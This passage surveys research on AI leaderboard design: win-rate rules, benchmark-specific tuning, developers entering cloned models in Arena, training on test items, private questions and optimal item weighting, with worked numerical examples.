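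A better test would be to look at what developers release after a rival improves unexpectedly. Suppose one developer's models suddenly get better at maths. Models that others release in the next few weeks will have mostly finished training already, so a response could only show up in later models, such as those released six months afterwards. If these improve unusually fast at maths, competition may be the reason, although their developers may also have learned from the leader's methods.

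### Win rates and specialists

A leaderboard's rule for combining results can favour generalists or specialists. Donahue and Raghavan (2026), cited by Raman and colleagues, show that standard win rates can encourage developers to build similar models, while some weighted win rates encourage specialisation.

Suppose existing models score 70 on both coding and writing. A developer can build a generalist that scores 71 on both, or a specialist that scores 95 on coding and 60 on writing. If coding and writing tasks are equally common, the generalist beats the existing models in every comparison and the specialist beats them in only half. But for people who can choose a model for each task, the generalist raises the average score only from 70 to 71, while the specialist raises it to 82.5. Weighting each win by its margin would favour the specialist, which would average 12.5 points per task, compared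 with 1 for the generalist.

Developers can also tune a finished model for a particular benchmark. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) treat this as a game in which a benchmark designer sets the rules and developers then choose how much to invest in benchmark-specific post-training. They ask whether the resulting ranking still matches the models' underlying quality.

When two developers compete and care about their chance of winning, the leaderboard's effect depends on what tuning costs each of them. An extra rating point is worth the same to both, so if their costs are equal, they add the same number of points and the better model stays ahead. Suppose A starts 20 points ahead of B and each further point of tuning costs more than the last. If both add 30 points, A is still 20 ahead, and both have paid for the tuning. If each successive point costs B half as much as it costs A, B adds twice as many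 points. When A adds 30, B adds 60 and finishes ten points ahead with the worse underlying model.

### Entering the same model twice

A developer can also raise its chance of finishing first without improving its model. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses developers that enter identical or nearly identical copies of a model. Each copy receives its own votes, and the developer benefits from whichever copy is luckiest. Adding a copy changes the competition for every other model, but Hays and colleagues prove that this effect is small when there are enough votes. If there are also enough models, an extra copy benefits the developer when the model has a realistic but uncertain chance of first place.

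If n developers have equally good models and one developer enters k copies while the others enter one each, that developer comes first with probability k/(k + n − 1). With ten developers, entering five copies raises the chance from 10% to 36%. This is the Tullock formula, with copies as the lottery tickets. As in the earlier contest with ten agents, if first place is worth 100 and each copy costs 1, each developer enters nine copies in equilibrium, so the platform has to compare 90 models instead of ten.

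Luck matters because models near the top have similar ratings. When Hays and colleagues wrote, Arena's first-ranked model beat the twentieth 58% of the time, a gap of about 56 rating points, or three points per place. A model with 5,000 votes has a standard error of about five points. If a developer enters two copies of the same model, the higher of the two scores will be on average about three points above what a single entry would get, enough to gain roughly one place.

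Hays and colleagues simulated votes with up to five clones of each model, treating Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true quality. A single clone moved some models up by seven places or more. The gains were larger in categories with few votes per pair of models, and they went to models whose scores were close to several others'. The simulations don't measure how often developers clone their models.

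Hays and colleagues cite an experiment in which Singh and colleagues (2025) submitted identical copies of models to Arena and saw one copy finish several places above another, although the confidence intervals overlapped. Singh and colleagues also examined private testing, in which a developer collects votes on several unreleased variants and publishes only the best.

Private testing can select for luck, real improvement or both. Suppose a developer tests ten variants whose true ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the votes add random error with the same standard deviation. The top-scoring variant will appear about 22 points better than average, but only about 11 of those points are real. If the platform discards the test votes and collects new ones after release, the developer loses the points that came from luck but still has a model that Arena's voters prefer, though its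 paying customers may not.

#### Asking developers to rank their own models

Hays and colleagues propose a remedy called You-Rank-We-Rank. Developers rank their own models before the votes come in, and the platform doesn't let any model score higher than one its developer ranked above it. The platform can apply this rule without knowing which models are copies. Suppose a developer enters two copies and ranks the first above the second. If the first scores 1400 and the second 1410, the platform lowers the second to 1400. If the scores are reversed, both stand. In both cases, the developer's best score is the one its first copy earned, so entering a second copy gains almost nothing.

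However, developers may not rank their models honestly. Suppose a developer has a strong closed model and a slightly weaker open one that could win the leaderboard for open models. If the developer ranks the closed model first and that model gets unlucky votes, the open model's score falls too. To avoid this, the developer may rank the open model first. The platform can remove this incentive by applying the rule separately within each leaderboard. Another version of the rule ignores the developer's ranking when the votes clearly separate two models, which limits the harm from honest mistakes.

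### Training on the test

A developer can raise its rank on a benchmark with fixed questions by training its model on those questions. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues calculate in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would need to train on to reach first place. They assume that training on a task gives a perfect score on it and leaves all other scores unchanged. In practice, training on a task may not give a perfect score, and may even make the model worse at other tasks.

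A leaderboard's effect on what developers build depends on how the benchmark combines its task scores. Suppose the benchmark averages ten tasks, and a model scores 70% while the leader scores 80%. The model must gain 100 percentage points across the tasks to catch up. If it scores 40% on two of them, training that raises both to 100% would add 120 points and put it first.

Ranking models by mean win rate limits how much a developer can gain by training on any one task. Suppose there are 11 models, and on every task the leader beats nine of the others while the developer's model beats five. Coming first on a task raises the developer's model from a 50% win rate to 100% and lowers the leader's from 90% to 80%, which closes the gap by 60 percentage points. The gap over ten tasks totals 400 points, so the developer has to train on seven tasks instead of two to overtake the leader.

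Gordienko and colleagues found the same difference in real results. They used results from 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 4,507 models on the 24 reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. The table shows the share of tasks that the median model would need.

| Scoring rule | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 28% | 54% |
| Median score | 40% | 50% |
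| Pairwise majority | 51% | 50% |
| Mean win rate | 78% | 92% |

Under pairwise majority, a model comes first if it does at least as well as each rival on at least half the tasks.

The median model has little reason to cheat to reach first place, so models near the top matter more. On MMLU, training on five subjects or fewer would be enough for three of the 22 models (14%) to rank first under mean scoring. Under mean win rate, it would be enough for only one, which must be the model already in first place. On BIG-Bench Hard, training on five tasks would be enough for about 44 models under mean scoring and 22 under mean win rate. Win rates therefore protect the top of that leaderboard less than one might expect from the medians.

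Gordienko and colleagues also prove that, under mean win rate, finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to train on is computationally hard in general. This offers little protection in practice, because they could solve the problem exactly for both benchmarks with ordinary software.

A model's mean win rate depends on which other models are included, as in a head-to-head tournament, so entering copies of a model can change the ranking. HELM, Stanford's evaluation suite, first used mean win rates, but its 2025 version switched to mean scores, partly because of this dependence. Pairwise majority avoids this dependence for any given pair of models but can produce a cycle with no clear winner, although Gordienko and colleagues found a clear winner on both benchmarks.

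Keeping the questions private is another defence, but it may also change what developers aim for. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates six developers that compete for customers while evaluators, funders and regulators respond to their scores. Switching from public to private questions brought scores closer to user satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further from it on a few, depending on which skills the private questions rewarded. Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, and the size of the gap between scores and satisfaction depends partly on how the simulation defines satisfaction.

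### Weighting items when laboratories compete

Most benchmarks give every question the same weight, although some questions reward more useful improvements than others. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, work out what the weights should be if a laboratory chooses its investments in response to them. For a single item, the best weight is

v = wx/(x + rs),

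where w is the item's value to society, x is how readily its score responds to investment, s is the variance of the noise in the score, and r is the laboratory's aversion to risk. A useful item should therefore count for less if it is hard to improve or noisy. Suppose two unrelated items each have w = 1 and x = 1, but s is 1 for the first and 4 for the second. If r is 1, the best weights are 0.5 and 0.2, so the noisy item gets 40% of the weight of the other.

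Haupt and colleagues also used a family of models with 4 billion parameters to estimate which kind of training would most cheaply improve performance on real benchmark items. Fine-tuning on examples was cheapest for 50% of items, reinforcement learning for 35% and more pretraining for 14%. Giving every item equal weight could therefore push laboratories towards whatever fine-tuning improves, although the costs may be very different for the much larger models at the top of leaderboards.

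In the two-laboratory version, identical laboratories that are indifferent to risk compete, and the one with the higher score wins the larger prize. Doubling all the weights no longer strengthens the incentive, because it doesn't change who wins. The size of the incentive now comes from the gap between the prizes, and the designer can influence the incentive only by choosing how much weight to put on noisy items.

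The formula keeps its shape, with two changes. The items' value is halved, because both laboratories pay for their effort but society uses only the winner's model. A new number, which depends on the prize gap, also replaces r, and it can be negative. For the same two items, this gives:

| Gap between the prizes | Weight of the noisy item (clean item = 1) |
|---|---|
| 2.3 | 0.63 |
| 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 6.2 | 1.50 |

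When the prize gap is small, the designer gives more weight to the clean item so that effort counts for more. A large gap would lead the laboratories to spend more than their improvements are worth, so the designer gives extra weight to the noisy item. The added noise weakens the incentives of evenly matched rivals.

Deliberately adding noise would be a poor choice for a leaderboard that customers also use to judge which model is better. The theoretical model leaves out that purpose. It also assumes that society uses only the winner's model, which doesn't fit the OpenRouter data, where traffic has spread across more developers. If people also use the runner-up's model, its improvements aren't wasted, and the leaderboard's designer has less reason to discourage effort.
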